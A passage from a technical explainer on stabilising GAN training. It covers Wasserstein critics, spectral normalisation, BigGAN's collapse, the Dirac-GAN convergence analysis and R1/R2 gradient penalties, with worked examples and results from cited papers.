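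The penalty also helped on images. Fedus and colleagues tested 27 hyperparameter settings per model on coloured digits, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. With a gradient penalty, the non-saturating GAN was more robust and had higher Inception scores on CIFAR-10. Overall, it performed about as well as WGAN-GP, using one discriminator update per generator update instead of five. A second penalty, which samples points around the real data rather than between real and generated samples, worked about equally well.

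The Wasserstein loss still had some advantages. Both clipped and penalised WGANs were robust to hyperparameters on the synthetic tasks, and WGAN-GP's samples scored best under a separately trained Wasserstein critic on two of the three image data sets. But on CelebA, WGAN-GP produced no faces under some settings. These results suggest that much of WGAN-GP's benefit comes from controlling the discriminator's gradient, which can be done without the Wasserstein distance.

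### Do critics estimate the Wasserstein distance?

The original argument also assumes that the critic comes close to the optimal one. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, checked this by comparing critics' estimates with distances from a standard optimal-transport solver. They included a method that doesn't need a Lipschitz critic. For any function φ, its c-transform is

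φᶜ(y) = min over x of (‖x − y‖ − φ(x)).

For any φ, the definition of φᶜ ensures that φ(x) + φᶜ(y) is at most ‖x − y‖ for every pair x and y, so the average of φ over real samples plus the average of φᶜ over generated samples cannot exceed W. In practice, the method takes the minimum over only the current batch of samples.

In one experiment, Mallasto and colleagues trained critics for 500 updates to measure the distance between two sets of 512 images:

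| Data set | Solver's distance | Weight clipping | Gradient penalty | c-transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.65 | 2.03 | 4.21 | 12.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.78 | 4.00 | 11.10 | 24.77 |
| CelebA | 43.07 | 20.93 | 28.17 | 43.06 |

Clipping gives low estimates partly because a clipped critic is only supposed to give K · W, where the scale factor K is unknown. Training was also short, at 500 updates. In a longer run on CIFAR-10, neither the clipped nor the penalised critic had fully converged after 15,000 updates.

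Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues addressed both objections in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021). They trained WGAN-GP critics for 300,000 updates on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and divided each estimate by the largest gradient norm found on the sampled lines. That norm is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the result is at least as large as it would be if they had divided by the constant itself. The true distance was 41.21, and the estimates were still about ten times too small across a range of penalty weights, batch sizes, learning rates and architectures.

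These tests may be harder than GAN training in one respect, because both sets in each pair consist of real images from the same collection. If the sets are random samples, they differ only in which images they contain, and a critic can reach the full distance only by memorising them. Generated images usually differ from real ones more systematically. However, Stanczuk and colleagues also found a gap when training a GAN on a two-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians, where the true distance was 6.92 times the normalised loss at the end of training.

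### Better estimates, blurrier faces

A critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance more accurately can produce worse images, which suggests that minimising this distance is not why WGANs work. Mallasto and colleagues trained GANs on CelebA for 50,000 generator updates. The c-transform estimated the distance between batches far more accurately than the gradient penalty did, but its faces were blurry and looked like averages of many faces. The gradient penalty produced the best images. Stanczuk and colleagues got the same result with a newer architecture and at higher resolution.

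Stanczuk and colleagues' explanation is that the distance between two batches differs from the distance between the distributions they come from. Even two batches from the same distribution are some distance apart, and in d dimensions this error shrinks only as n^(−1/d) with the batch size n. In 20 dimensions, a tenfold reduction requires 10²⁰ times as many samples. They cite an estimate that image collections like CIFAR-10 and CelebA vary in about 20 independent ways.

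A generator that minimises the batch distance can also do better with blurry averages than with perfect samples. Two random points from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions are about √(2d) apart, but each is only about √d from the mean. Matching each point in one batch to a nearby point in the other shortens the first distance, but in Stanczuk and colleagues' simulations, once d exceeded about 15, copies of the mean were still closer to a random batch than a second random batch was. With CelebA faces, the average distance from a batch of real faces was 47.91 for copies of the average face and 39.44 for a batch of cluster centres. A second batch of real faces was farther away than either.

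This is a convincing argument against the batch distance as a loss. It is weaker against the distance between the full distributions, which is zero only if the generator is exact. Stanczuk and colleagues conjecture that this distance is also unsuitable for images, because it compares them pixel by pixel. In support, they report that images stayed blurry with a smoothed distance that needs far fewer samples. But strong smoothing turns the Wasserstein distance into a different measure, so this test does not establish whether the unsmoothed distance is unsuitable.

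The duality theorem still holds, since it concerns an optimal critic, but these findings undermine the claim that practical WGANs train well because they minimise the Wasserstein distance. They also cast doubt on a practical benefit that Arjovsky and colleagues had reported, that the loss falls as the samples improve. Gulrajani and colleagues saw this too, on photographs of bedrooms, but in Stanczuk and colleagues' CelebA runs the loss of WGAN-GP did not fall as the images improved. Stanczuk and colleagues suggest that the loss measures the generator's performance relative to the current critic.

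The Lipschitz condition itself seems to be useful for another reason. Stanczuk and colleagues cite an argument by Schäfer and colleagues that an unregularised discriminator can tell real from generated images by differences too small to see. Adversarial examples exploit the same weakness in classifiers, and a generator that corrects such differences need not produce better-looking images. In a small test on the eight Gaussians, a discriminator with a proven Lipschitz constant of at most one improved both the Wasserstein GAN and the original GAN, although the original loss does not require this constraint.

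The failure may lie in particular estimators rather than in the Wasserstein distance itself. In *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) combine two objectives based on the c-transform. They report that their critic satisfies the Lipschitz constraint where standard methods fail to, that it estimates the distance accurately, and that the generated images are competitive. If so, an accurate estimate does not by itself ruin the images. But they tested image generation on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, while the blurry results came from the larger photographs in CelebA.

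## Spectral normalisation of GAN discriminators

Unlike the gradient penalty, spectral normalisation constrains the discriminator's weights directly, by dividing each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced it for GANs in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. They mostly used it with the non-saturating loss, without appealing to the Wasserstein distance.

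### The algorithm

For each layer of the discriminator, the method stores an unrestricted matrix W and a unit vector u, which starts out random. One update works as follows:

1. Compute Wᵀu and rescale it to length one. Call the result v.
2. Compute Wv. Its length σ is the estimate of the spectral norm, and Wv/σ becomes the new u.
3. Run the discriminator with W̄ = W/σ in place of W.
4. Update W with the gradient of the loss, differentiating through the division by σ.

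The first two steps are a single round of power iteration. One round is enough because W changes little between updates, so the stored u already points in nearly the right direction. For W = diag(3, 1) and a u halfway between the axes, the first estimate is 2.86, slightly below the true norm of 3, so W̄ is about diag(1.05, 0.35) and has norm 1.05. Miyato and colleagues measured norms mostly between 1 and 1.05 while training on CIFAR-10.

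Step 4 changes what the discriminator learns. Let V be the quantity that the discriminator's updates push up, and G its gradient with respect to W̄. Once u and v have converged, the gradient with respect to W is

(1/σ) · (G − λuvᵀ),

where λ is the sum of the products of matching entries of G and W̄. Take W = diag(3, 1) again, with σ = 3 and W̄ = diag(1, ⅓), and suppose that raising either diagonal entry of W̄ would raise V at the same rate, so that G is the identity. Then λ is 4/3, uvᵀ is diag(1, 0), and the gradient is diag(−1/9, 1/3). The update lowers the larger entry of W and raises the smaller one. After the next normalisation, the larger entry is back at 1 and the smaller one is above ⅓. When λ is positive, as here, the second term acts as a penalty that keeps a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction.

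Unlike spectral normalisation, some other constraints encourage a discriminator to rely on few features. Weight normalisation, for example, rescales each row of W to length one. A 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) stretches no vector, but one whose rows are both (1, 0) stretches the first coordinate by √2 and discards the second. A discriminator can therefore get a steeper slope by using fewer features. Miyato and colleagues found a few large singular values and many small ones in the first five layers of discriminators trained with weight normalisation or weight clipping. The values were more evenly spread with spectral normalisation. This fits Gulrajani and colleagues' finding that critics trained with weight clipping are too simple.

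### Why the network need not be 1-Lipschitz

Dividing the weights of a fully connected layer by their exact spectral norm gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of one. As a shortcut for convolutions, Miyato and colleagues reshape a kernel with d_in input channels, d_out output channels and a size of h × w into a matrix with d_out rows and d_in · h · w columns, then divide by the spectral norm of this matrix. The matrix maps one patch of the image to the output at one position. The convolution applies it to many overlapping patches, so a change to one pixel affects several outputs.

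Consider a 3 × 3 kernel with one input and one output channel, in which every entry is ⅓. Reshaped, it is a single row of nine numbers with length one, so the normalisation leaves it alone. But on an image where every pixel is 1, the convolution outputs 3 everywhere except at the edges. On a large image, its spectral norm is therefore close to 3. If the convolution wraps around at the edges, the norm is exactly 3. Brau and colleagues give the exact condition for that case, which is that the kernel's matrix at every spatial frequency has norm at most one. (They describe Miyato and colleagues' method as dividing by the norm of the convolution itself, which is not what the original paper does.)

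With a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, each pixel belongs to at most nine patches, so the convolution's norm is at most √9 = 3 times that of the reshaped matrix. With a 4 × 4 kernel that moves two pixels at a time, the factor is 2. Miyato and colleagues' standard discriminator has four layers of the first kind and three of the second, so its Lipschitz bound is 3⁴ · 2³ = 648 rather than 1, though the true constant may be much smaller.

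Such a factor would invalidate a certified radius. It would also matter for Neural Lander, a drone controller that uses the same normalisation and needs a known Lipschitz bound for its stability proof. A GAN discriminator doesn't need the bound to have a particular value. The factor depends on the kernel and can change during training. Only its upper limit is predefined, although Miyato and colleagues dismiss the difference as a predefined constant.

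### Results and computing time

Miyato and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a more varied set of photographs that they used at 48 by 48 pixels. They trained each method with six optimiser settings, for 100,000 generator updates each, and reported the best. Besides the Inception score, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of an image classifier's internal features on real and generated images. A lower FID is better. All rows below use the same type of convolutional network:

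| Method | Inception score, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | Inception score, STL-10 | FID, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 | 7.57 | 64.2 |
| WGAN-GP | 6.68 | 40.2 | 8.42 | 55.1 |
| Non-saturating loss with gradient penalty | 6.93 | 37.7 | – | – |
| Orthonormal regularisation | 7.40 | 29.0 | 8.56 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 7.42 | 29.3 | 8.28 | 53.1 |
| Real images | 11.24 | 7.8 | 26.08 | 7.9 |

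Spectral normalisation clearly beat weight clipping on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, it had a better FID than WGAN-GP but a worse Inception score. Orthonormal regularisation, which uses the same kind of penalty as Parseval networks to push all singular values towards one, was about as good as spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 and better on STL-10. With twice as many updates, spectral normalisation reached an Inception score of 8.69 on STL-10, level with orthonormal regularisation's 8.67, but still had a slightly worse FID.

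Spectral normalisation's advantage in robustness to training settings is more convincing. Three of the six settings used a learning rate of 0.001, five to ten times the rate in the other three. With these higher rates, WGAN-GP failed to train good generators on either data set, while spectral normalisation still worked.

On all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels, GANs without normalisation or with layer normalisation collapsed early. GANs with orthonormal regularisation stopped improving after about 20,000 updates, while those with spectral normalisation kept improving and reached an Inception score of 21.1. Miyato and colleagues believed they were the first to produce decent images of all these classes with a single generator and discriminator. They did not test weight clipping or WGAN-GP on this task.

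Spectral normalisation adds little computation because it multiplies each matrix by two vectors per update, whereas the last convolution of the CIFAR-10 discriminator applies its matrix at 16 positions in every image, or 1,024 times for a batch of 64. Training on CIFAR-10 took 10–20% longer than with weight normalisation but was significantly faster than WGAN-GP, whose penalty requires another forward and backward pass. On STL-10, training took almost the same time as without normalisation. The best setting there also used one discriminator update per generator update instead of five, so even with twice as many iterations, training finished sooner than WGAN-GP's ordinary run.

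### Bounded input gradients

Miyato and colleagues motivate spectral normalisation by looking at the slope of the best discriminator. In the original GAN, this discriminator's raw score is log p_r(x) − log p_g(x), which can be arbitrarily steep. If the real and generated data are one-dimensional Gaussians centred at 0 and 1, both with standard deviation 0.01, the slope has magnitude 10,000 everywhere. A Lipschitz bound rules out such steep discriminators and so limits the gradients that reach the generator.

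*Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2020) found that dividing by the convolution's true norm worked less well than the shortcut on CIFAR-10. Gradients vanished during training, and the Inception score was lower. The true norm is never smaller than the norm of the reshaped kernel, which the shortcut uses, so dividing by the true norm can shrink the discriminator's outputs more. Multiplying all the strictly normalised weights by 1.75 made the Inception score and gradients similar to the shortcut's. Over eight layers, this factor raises the product bound on the Lipschitz constant from 1 to about 88. The method therefore doesn't work because it holds the Lipschitz constant to one, and a bound that is too tight can harm training.

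### Exploding and vanishing parameter gradients

Lin and colleagues' own explanation concerns the gradients with respect to the discriminator's weights, which determine its updates. For one layer, this gradient is the outer product of the layer's input h and the sensitivity δ of the final score to the layer's output, so its size is ‖δ‖ · ‖h‖. If the network has no constant vectors b, every matrix has norm at most one and the activations are ReLUs, the earlier layers cannot lengthen the network's input x, so ‖h‖ ≤ ‖x‖. The later layers cannot amplify a change, so ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. The gradient's size is therefore at most ‖x‖ for each layer and √L · ‖x‖ for all L layers together.

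A bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant does not bound the gradients with respect to its weights. The function 0.001 · (1,000 · x) has Lipschitz constant one, but its derivative with respect to the first factor is 1,000x. Normalising each layer prevents such imbalances. In a GAN trained on MNIST, Lin and colleagues found extremely large gradients in some layers without normalisation and none with it. The guarantee is weaker when the normalisation uses the norm of a reshaped convolution kernel, because the layer's actual norm can then exceed one.

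Gradients can also vanish, either because large weights push the loss into a flat region or because small weights shrink the signal at every layer. LeCun initialisation, a standard remedy from 1998, gives the starting weights a variance of one over the number of inputs to each neuron. Spectral normalisation has a similar effect. The squared entries of an m × n matrix add up to the sum of its squared singular values. At most min(m, n) singular values are nonzero, and normalisation caps each at one, so the average squared entry is at most 1/max(m, n). For a typical hidden convolution, the longer side of the reshaped kernel is the number of inputs to each neuron, so the average squared weight is at most LeCun's variance.

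The argument holds for any matrix, so the weights' variance must stay below this limit throughout training, apart from small errors in σ. The paper nevertheless reports this as an empirical finding. The limit also rules out only weights that are too large. Lin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the variance, smaller than the limit by a logarithmic factor, but only for random Gaussian weights, as at the start of training. Their run without normalisation is better evidence, because the variance grew, the gradients shrank and the images got worse.

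Lin and colleagues also used the theory to design a variant, BSSN. It divides the weights by the average of two spectral norms, one computed with the output channels as rows and the other with the input channels as rows, then multiplies the result by a tuned constant. FID improved from 31.4 to 26.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 75.1 to 69.0 on ImageNet. Without the constant, the ImageNet run failed, with an FID of 265. These gains support the idea that the scale of the weights matters, though the extra tuned parameter gives BSSN an advantage in the comparison. The theory does not predict the best scale. In tests with LeCun initialisation, Lin and colleagues found two separate good values, around 0.2 and 1.2, which they could not explain. They accept that gradient control is probably not the only reason for the method's success.

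### BigGAN's collapse

The most demanding test was BigGAN, described in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018). They applied spectral normalisation to both the generator and the discriminator, and trained on ImageNet with eight times the batch size and about twice the parameters of the previous model. The Inception score rose from 52.5 to 99.3, but training became less stable. The smaller model had been stable for a million updates, while BigGAN collapsed after about 165,000. Image quality fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred updates, so Brock and colleagues used copies of the network saved just before the collapse.

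They first suspected the generator, where the spectral norms of a few unnormalised weight matrices grew during training and exploded at the collapse. Limiting these norms stopped the growth but not the collapse. They then added the R1 penalty to the discriminator's loss,

(γ/2) · E‖∇D(x)‖²,

where the average is over real images. With γ = 10, training no longer collapsed, but the Inception score fell by 45%. The lowest strength that prevented a sudden collapse was γ = 1, which still reduced the score by 20%. Dropout in the discriminator also stabilised training, with a maximum score of 70.

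BigGAN's discriminator was not provably 1-Lipschitz. Besides the reshaped kernels, it contains residual blocks, each of which can raise the bound, and an attention layer, which has no global Lipschitz constant. The collapse is therefore evidence about spectral normalisation as practitioners use it, rather than about an exact Lipschitz constraint.

Two further experiments suggest that instability has causes that limiting the weights does not address. When Brock and colleagues froze the generator shortly before a collapse, the discriminator remained stable. When they froze the discriminator instead, the generator collapsed at once and the discriminator's loss rose from its normal range of 0 to 3 to above 300. They concluded that the instability comes from the interaction of the two networks. The discriminator had also memorised its training data, correctly classifying over 98% of the training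 images as real but only 50–55% of new ones. On a data set of 292 million images, about two hundred times the size of ImageNet, training remained stable for hundreds of thousands of updates. More data may therefore help, but smaller discriminators, which can memorise less, only made the images worse.

### Comparison with other regularisers

In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) asked which method a practitioner with limited computing time should choose. They trained GANs on 128 by 128 pixel images of celebrity faces and bedrooms, using hyperparameters from the literature and from an automatic search. For each method, they looked at the FIDs of the best 5% of models and at how many hyperparameter settings it takes to reach a given quality.

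Both spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty improved on the unregularised baseline, while batch normalisation in the discriminator made results worse. In one comparison, reaching an FID below 100 with the gradient penalty required trying at least six settings, whereas spectral normalisation did better with two. Spectral normalisation also helped with the Wasserstein and least-squares losses and with a second architecture. The fixed training length probably disadvantaged the gradient penalty, since Kurach and colleagues found that models trained with it were likely to improve with another 100,000 steps.

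"A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs" recommends the non-saturating loss with spectral normalisation as a default, and adding the gradient penalty if there is enough computing time. It suggests that the combination helps partly because spectral normalisation alone does not make convolutional discriminators 1-Lipschitz. None of the methods it tested fully solved the stability problem.

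Later GANs often relied on gradient penalties. *A Systematic Survey of Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that many leading models used penalties that push the discriminator's gradient towards zero, as R1 does. Diffusion models have since improved on the previous best image quality, according to *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026). It is unclear how many of the leading GANs of 2025 and 2026 still use spectral normalisation.

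## The Dirac-GAN: when a Lipschitz critic does not converge

The BigGAN experiments suggested that the interaction between generator and discriminator is a source of instability. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) studied this interaction in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, using a two-parameter GAN small enough to analyse by hand.

### A GAN with two parameters

All the real data lie at the point 0 on a line, and the generator puts all its samples at θ. This is the parallel-lines example without the vertical coordinate. The discriminator's raw score is D(x) = ψx, so its Lipschitz constant is |ψ|. Mescheder and colleagues call this setup the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which has all its probability at a single point. The only equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every point a score of 0, or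 a probability of one half of being real.

With the original GAN loss, the discriminator pushes log σ(−ψθ) up and the generator pushes it down, where σ is the sigmoid function. If both networks update at the same time with learning rate h, one step is

θ ← θ + h · s · ψ

ψ ← ψ − h · s · θ,

where s = σ(ψθ), which is about ½ near the equilibrium. (Mescheder and colleagues give ψ the opposite sign, which makes no difference to the results.)

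Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The discriminator's slope becomes negative, which gives higher scores to points further left, so the generator moves left towards the data. The slope keeps getting steeper as long as θ is positive, so it is steepest when the generator reaches 0, and the generator moves past the data. The slope then starts to flatten and reverse, and the generator overshoots again from the other side.

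Even a generator that starts exactly at 0 moves away if the discriminator's slope ψ is nonzero. The discriminator's update is zero at that point for any ψ, so the slope doesn't flatten before it pushes the generator off 0.

### The eigenvalue test

Near an equilibrium, a training step approximately multiplies the error (the current parameters minus their equilibrium values) by a matrix, the Jacobian of the update map at the equilibrium. If all of the matrix's eigenvalues have absolute value below one, training converges from every starting point close enough to the equilibrium. If any eigenvalue has absolute value above one, training generally does not converge. If the largest absolute value is exactly one, the test is inconclusive.

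An update can pass this test without being a contraction. The earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) passes because both of its eigenvalues are 0.5.

For simultaneous gradient updates, each eigenvalue of the training step has the form 1 + hμ, where μ is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of the update directions. The real part of μ determines whether the error grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part makes it rotate. If μ = −a + bi, then 1 + hμ has absolute value below one exactly when a is positive and

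h < 2a / (a² + b²).

Training can therefore converge only if every μ has a negative real part. If rotation is strong and damping is weak, the learning rate h must also be very small. The limit on h is 4 for a = 0.5 and b = 0, but about 0.08 for a = 0.01 and b = 0.5.

In the Dirac-GAN, the update directions near the equilibrium are ψ/2 for θ and −θ/2 for ψ. Their Jacobian has rows (0, ½) and (−½, 0), and its eigenvalues are ±0.5i. These have no real part, so the parameters rotate around the equilibrium without damping. At a learning rate of 0.1, the eigenvalues of a step are 1 ± 0.05i, with absolute value √1.0025, or about 1.00125. Each step therefore moves the parameters about 0.125% further from the equilibrium. A full circle takes about 126 steps and increases the distance by 17%. A learning rate of 0.01 reduces the growth to 1.6% per circle. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance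 increases for every learning rate and every starting point other than the equilibrium.

With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the parameters move in a circle. If the two networks update in turn instead of together, the eigenvalues have absolute value exactly one at ordinary learning rates, and in experiments the parameters cycled around the equilibrium with no sign of convergence. Extra discriminator updates do not change this.

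The circles can be arbitrarily small. If training with tiny steps starts at a distance of 0.01 from the equilibrium, the discriminator's Lipschitz constant never exceeds 0.01, but training still does not converge. Convergence requires the constant to approach zero, and an upper limit of one does not make it do so.

The non-saturating loss, which most practitioners use, has the same eigenvalues of ±0.5i, so simultaneous updates fail to converge for it too. With infinitely small steps, training does converge, but the distance to the equilibrium shrinks only as 1/√t, where t is the training time, so halving the distance requires quadrupling the total training time.

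### Why WGAN and WGAN-GP also fail

In a Wasserstein GAN, the critic maximises −ψθ with |ψ| at most 1. Its best slope is −1 if θ is positive and 1 if θ is negative, so it jumps by 2 whenever the generator crosses the data. Gradient updates can't follow this jump because the gradient with respect to ψ is −θ, which is tiny near the equilibrium. At θ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, one critic update changes ψ by 0.001. Moving from one best slope to the other would take about 2,000 updates at that θ, but WGAN training typically uses five per generator update.

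The Lipschitz limit has no effect near the equilibrium, so it can't make training converge. If the parameters converged, |ψ| would eventually stay below 1, and the limit would no longer affect the updates. Each simultaneous step would then multiply the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²), or about 1.005 for h = 0.1. The parameters would move away, which contradicts the assumption that they converge.

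WGAN-GP fails for a different reason. Its penalty for the Dirac-GAN is (γ/2)(|ψ| − 1)², where γ is the penalty strength. This pushes the slope ψ towards 1 or −1, even when the generator already matches the data and the slope should be zero. Near the equilibrium, each critic update changes ψ by about hγ, however small θ and ψ are. Training can converge only if these updates shrink to zero, but with γ = 1 and h = 0.1 they stay close to 0.1.

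Both results assume a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of critic updates per generator update. Mescheder and colleagues note that a WGAN converges if the critic is optimal at every step, but in this example the learning rate would also have to shrink. With an optimal critic and h = 0.1, a generator at 0.03 would alternate between 0.03 and −0.07. Mescheder and colleagues also acknowledge that WGAN-GP works well in practice and leave the explanation to future research. A generator that does not converge can still produce good samples if it stays close to the data.

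### A penalty centred on zero

The remedy is to penalise any slope in the discriminator D at the data. The R1 penalty, which stopped BigGAN's collapse, is (γ/2) · E‖∇D(x)‖² over real samples, and R2 is the same expression over generated samples. Mescheder and colleagues introduced both as simplified versions of a penalty that Kevin Roth and colleagues had derived in 2017.

In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator has the same slope everywhere, so R1 and R2 are both (γ/2)ψ². This adds −γψ to the discriminator's update direction. The Jacobian now has rows (0, ½) and (−½, −γ), and its eigenvalues solve μ² + γμ + ¼ = 0:

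μ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼).

For γ = 1, the square root vanishes and both eigenvalues are −0.5. The rotation disappears, and the error shrinks by about 5% per step at a learning rate of 0.1. Any positive γ gives both eigenvalues a negative real part, but the speed of convergence varies:

| Penalty strength γ | Eigenvalues μ | Largest factor per step at h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | 1.0012 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.497i | 0.9962 |
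| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | 0.9500 |
| 2 | −0.134 and −1.866 | 0.9866 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.975 | 0.9975 |

A weak penalty leaves most of the rotation, while a strong one keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator receives only a small gradient and approaches the data slowly.

Adding Gaussian noise to both real and generated samples has a similar effect. Noise of standard deviation σ gives the same eigenvalues as a penalty of strength σ²/2, so σ = √2 also removes the rotation. Roth and colleagues derived their penalty as an approximation to such noise.

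### When the data provide the damping

A year earlier, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had proved that GAN training without a penalty converges near the equilibrium if the learning rate is small enough. Their main result assumes that the real and generated distributions have densities, or at least that both cover the same set of points near the equilibrium. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption because the generated point differs from the real one whenever θ is not zero, so the two results are compatible.

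The noise example shows why the assumption matters. If the real data are spread around 0, a sloping discriminator gives some real samples worse scores than others, which raises its loss even when the generator is perfect. Training therefore flattens the slope, as it would with a penalty. When all the data are at 0, the slope doesn't change any score, so it doesn't raise the loss.

The same thing can happen with images if real images lie on a low-dimensional surface in the space of all images. A discriminator can then slope in directions perpendicular to the surface without changing its score on any real image. When the generator matches the data, this slope doesn't affect the loss, but it can push the generator off the surface. Arjovsky and Bottou's argument about low-dimensional image sets suggests this case is more realistic than Nagarajan and Kolter's.

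Even where their theorem applies, the damping can be too weak to help. If the real and generated points each have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of lying at a single point, the formula for noise gives eigenvalues of about −0.0025 ± 0.5i. Simultaneous updates then converge only if the learning rate is below 0.02, so they do not converge at a rate of 0.1.

The Dirac-GAN proves only that training without a penalty can fail to converge. Mescheder and colleagues describe two types of stable equilibrium that other networks may have without a penalty. In their experiments on two-dimensional data, training without a penalty reached an equilibrium of one of these types, and R1 and R2 gave only slightly better results. The difference was larger on images. Without a penalty, GANs trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on celebrity faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels quickly collapsed to a few kinds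 of image, whereas training with R1 was stable.

### The general convergence theorem

For GANs with any number of parameters, Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with R1 or R2 converges to the set of equilibria at a geometric rate, meaning that the error falls by at least a fixed percentage per step in the long run. The theorem covers both simultaneous and alternating gradient updates. It has the following assumptions:

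- Training starts close enough to an equilibrium, and the learning rate is small enough.
- The generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator can output zero on and around the data.
- The loss has a non-zero slope and negative curvature at a score of zero. The original GAN loss satisfies this, and an extension covers the Wasserstein loss.
- Different parameters that represent the same equilibrium form a smooth surface, and the discriminator can detect any small departure of the generator from the data distribution.

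The proof again uses eigenvalues, here those of the Jacobian of the update directions, which near an equilibrium has block rows (0, −Bᵀ) and (B, −Q). The zero block means that the generator has no damping. Q is the damping on the discriminator, and B describes how the two networks affect each other. If Q is positive definite and B has full column rank, all eigenvalues have negative real parts, because every error in the generator causes a change in the discriminator, and Q damps that change. In the Dirac-GAN, Q is zero without a penalty and γ with one. In general, R1 and R2 add damping whenever a change in the discriminator's parameters would give the discriminator a slope at the data.

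The most restrictive assumption is that training starts near the equilibrium. The theorem doesn't specify how near, and a newly initialised generator produces noise, which is nothing like the data. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, while real training estimates them from small batches. Mescheder and colleagues leave the effect of finite samples, and generators that cannot match the data exactly, to future work.

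### R3GAN: when R1 is not enough

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found a case where R1 alone fails. They trained small convolutional GANs on StackedMNIST, whose images combine three handwritten digits as colour channels. The 1,000 possible combinations, called modes, are equally common, and a digit classifier can be used to count how many a generator produces.

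Huang and colleagues compared the classic GAN loss with a relativistic loss, which scores each generated sample G(z) relative to a real sample x. The discriminator is trained to increase log σ(D(x) − D(G(z))) and the generator to decrease it. Under the classic loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past a single decision boundary, even if they all resemble a few real images. The relativistic loss in effect places a boundary near each real sample. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that this loss has no local minima at which the generator leaves out part of the data.

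| Loss | Penalties | Modes covered | KL divergence from the uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 | diverged | – |
| Classic | R1 | diverged | – |

Adding R2 made training stable with either loss, and the relativistic loss then recovered the missing modes. The relativistic loss doesn't stabilize training by itself. In the Dirac-GAN, where the real score is always zero, it gives the same updates as the classic loss, so the parameters circle as before. Huang and colleagues prove that adding R1 or R2 makes training with the relativistic loss converge locally, under nearly the same assumptions as in the original theorem.

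R1 alone satisfies the conditions of that theorem, but training with it diverged early at every strength from 0.1 to 100. The theorem is local, and the networks started far from the equilibrium. R1 flattens the discriminator only at real samples, so the discriminator can become extremely steep at generated samples that lie elsewhere. Huang and colleagues observed that its gradient on generated samples exploded whenever training diverged. R2 flattens the discriminator at the generated samples. Once the two distributions match, R1 and R2 constrain the discriminator at the same points, so either is enough for the local theorem.

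R1 alone sometimes works. The widely used StyleGAN face generators rely on it, and Huang and colleagues themselves report that a simplified StyleGAN2 trains stably with R1.

R3GAN combines the new loss with a modern convolutional architecture and omits StyleGAN's many special techniques. On FFHQ, a set of portrait photographs, it reached an FID of 2.75 at 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It generates each image in one network evaluation, while a latent diffusion model that scored 4.98 needs 200.

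Most of this improvement came from changes to the architecture and training rather than directly from the loss. In shorter runs, removing StyleGAN2's special techniques raised FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and changes to the architecture then lowered it to 7.05. Longer training with tuned settings brought it to the final 2.75. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss allowed them to modernise the architecture. That is plausible, but the experiments don't include the new architecture with the old loss, so they can't confirm it.

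### Penalties without second derivatives

Researchers now also use adversarial training to speed up diffusion models, which normally generate an image or video by removing noise over many steps. They take a trained model and train it further against a discriminator until it produces good results in one step.

The discriminators in such systems can have billions of parameters, which makes R1 and R2 expensive. The penalty contains the gradient of D with respect to its input, and training needs the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights, so it has to differentiate twice. A finite-difference approximation avoids this by adding a little noise to the input and measuring how much the score changes:

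‖∇D(x)‖² ≈ E[(D(x + εz) − D(x))²] / ε²,

where z is standard Gaussian noise. For small ε, the score changes by about ε times the dot product of z and the gradient, and the average square of that dot product is the gradient's squared length. With a slope of 3 in one dimension and ε = 0.01, the average squared change is 0.0009, and dividing by 0.0001 gives 9.

A single noise sample gives a rough estimate, with a standard deviation about 1.4 times the true value even for a linear discriminator. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) use ε = 0.01 on compressed images of 4,096 numbers, so the noise vector has a typical length of 0.64, which is 64 times ε. The approximation can therefore miss slopes that change over shorter distances. To save more computation, the researchers apply R1 and R2 to only a quarter of each batch, and they saw no loss of quality.

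### Does training collapse without them?

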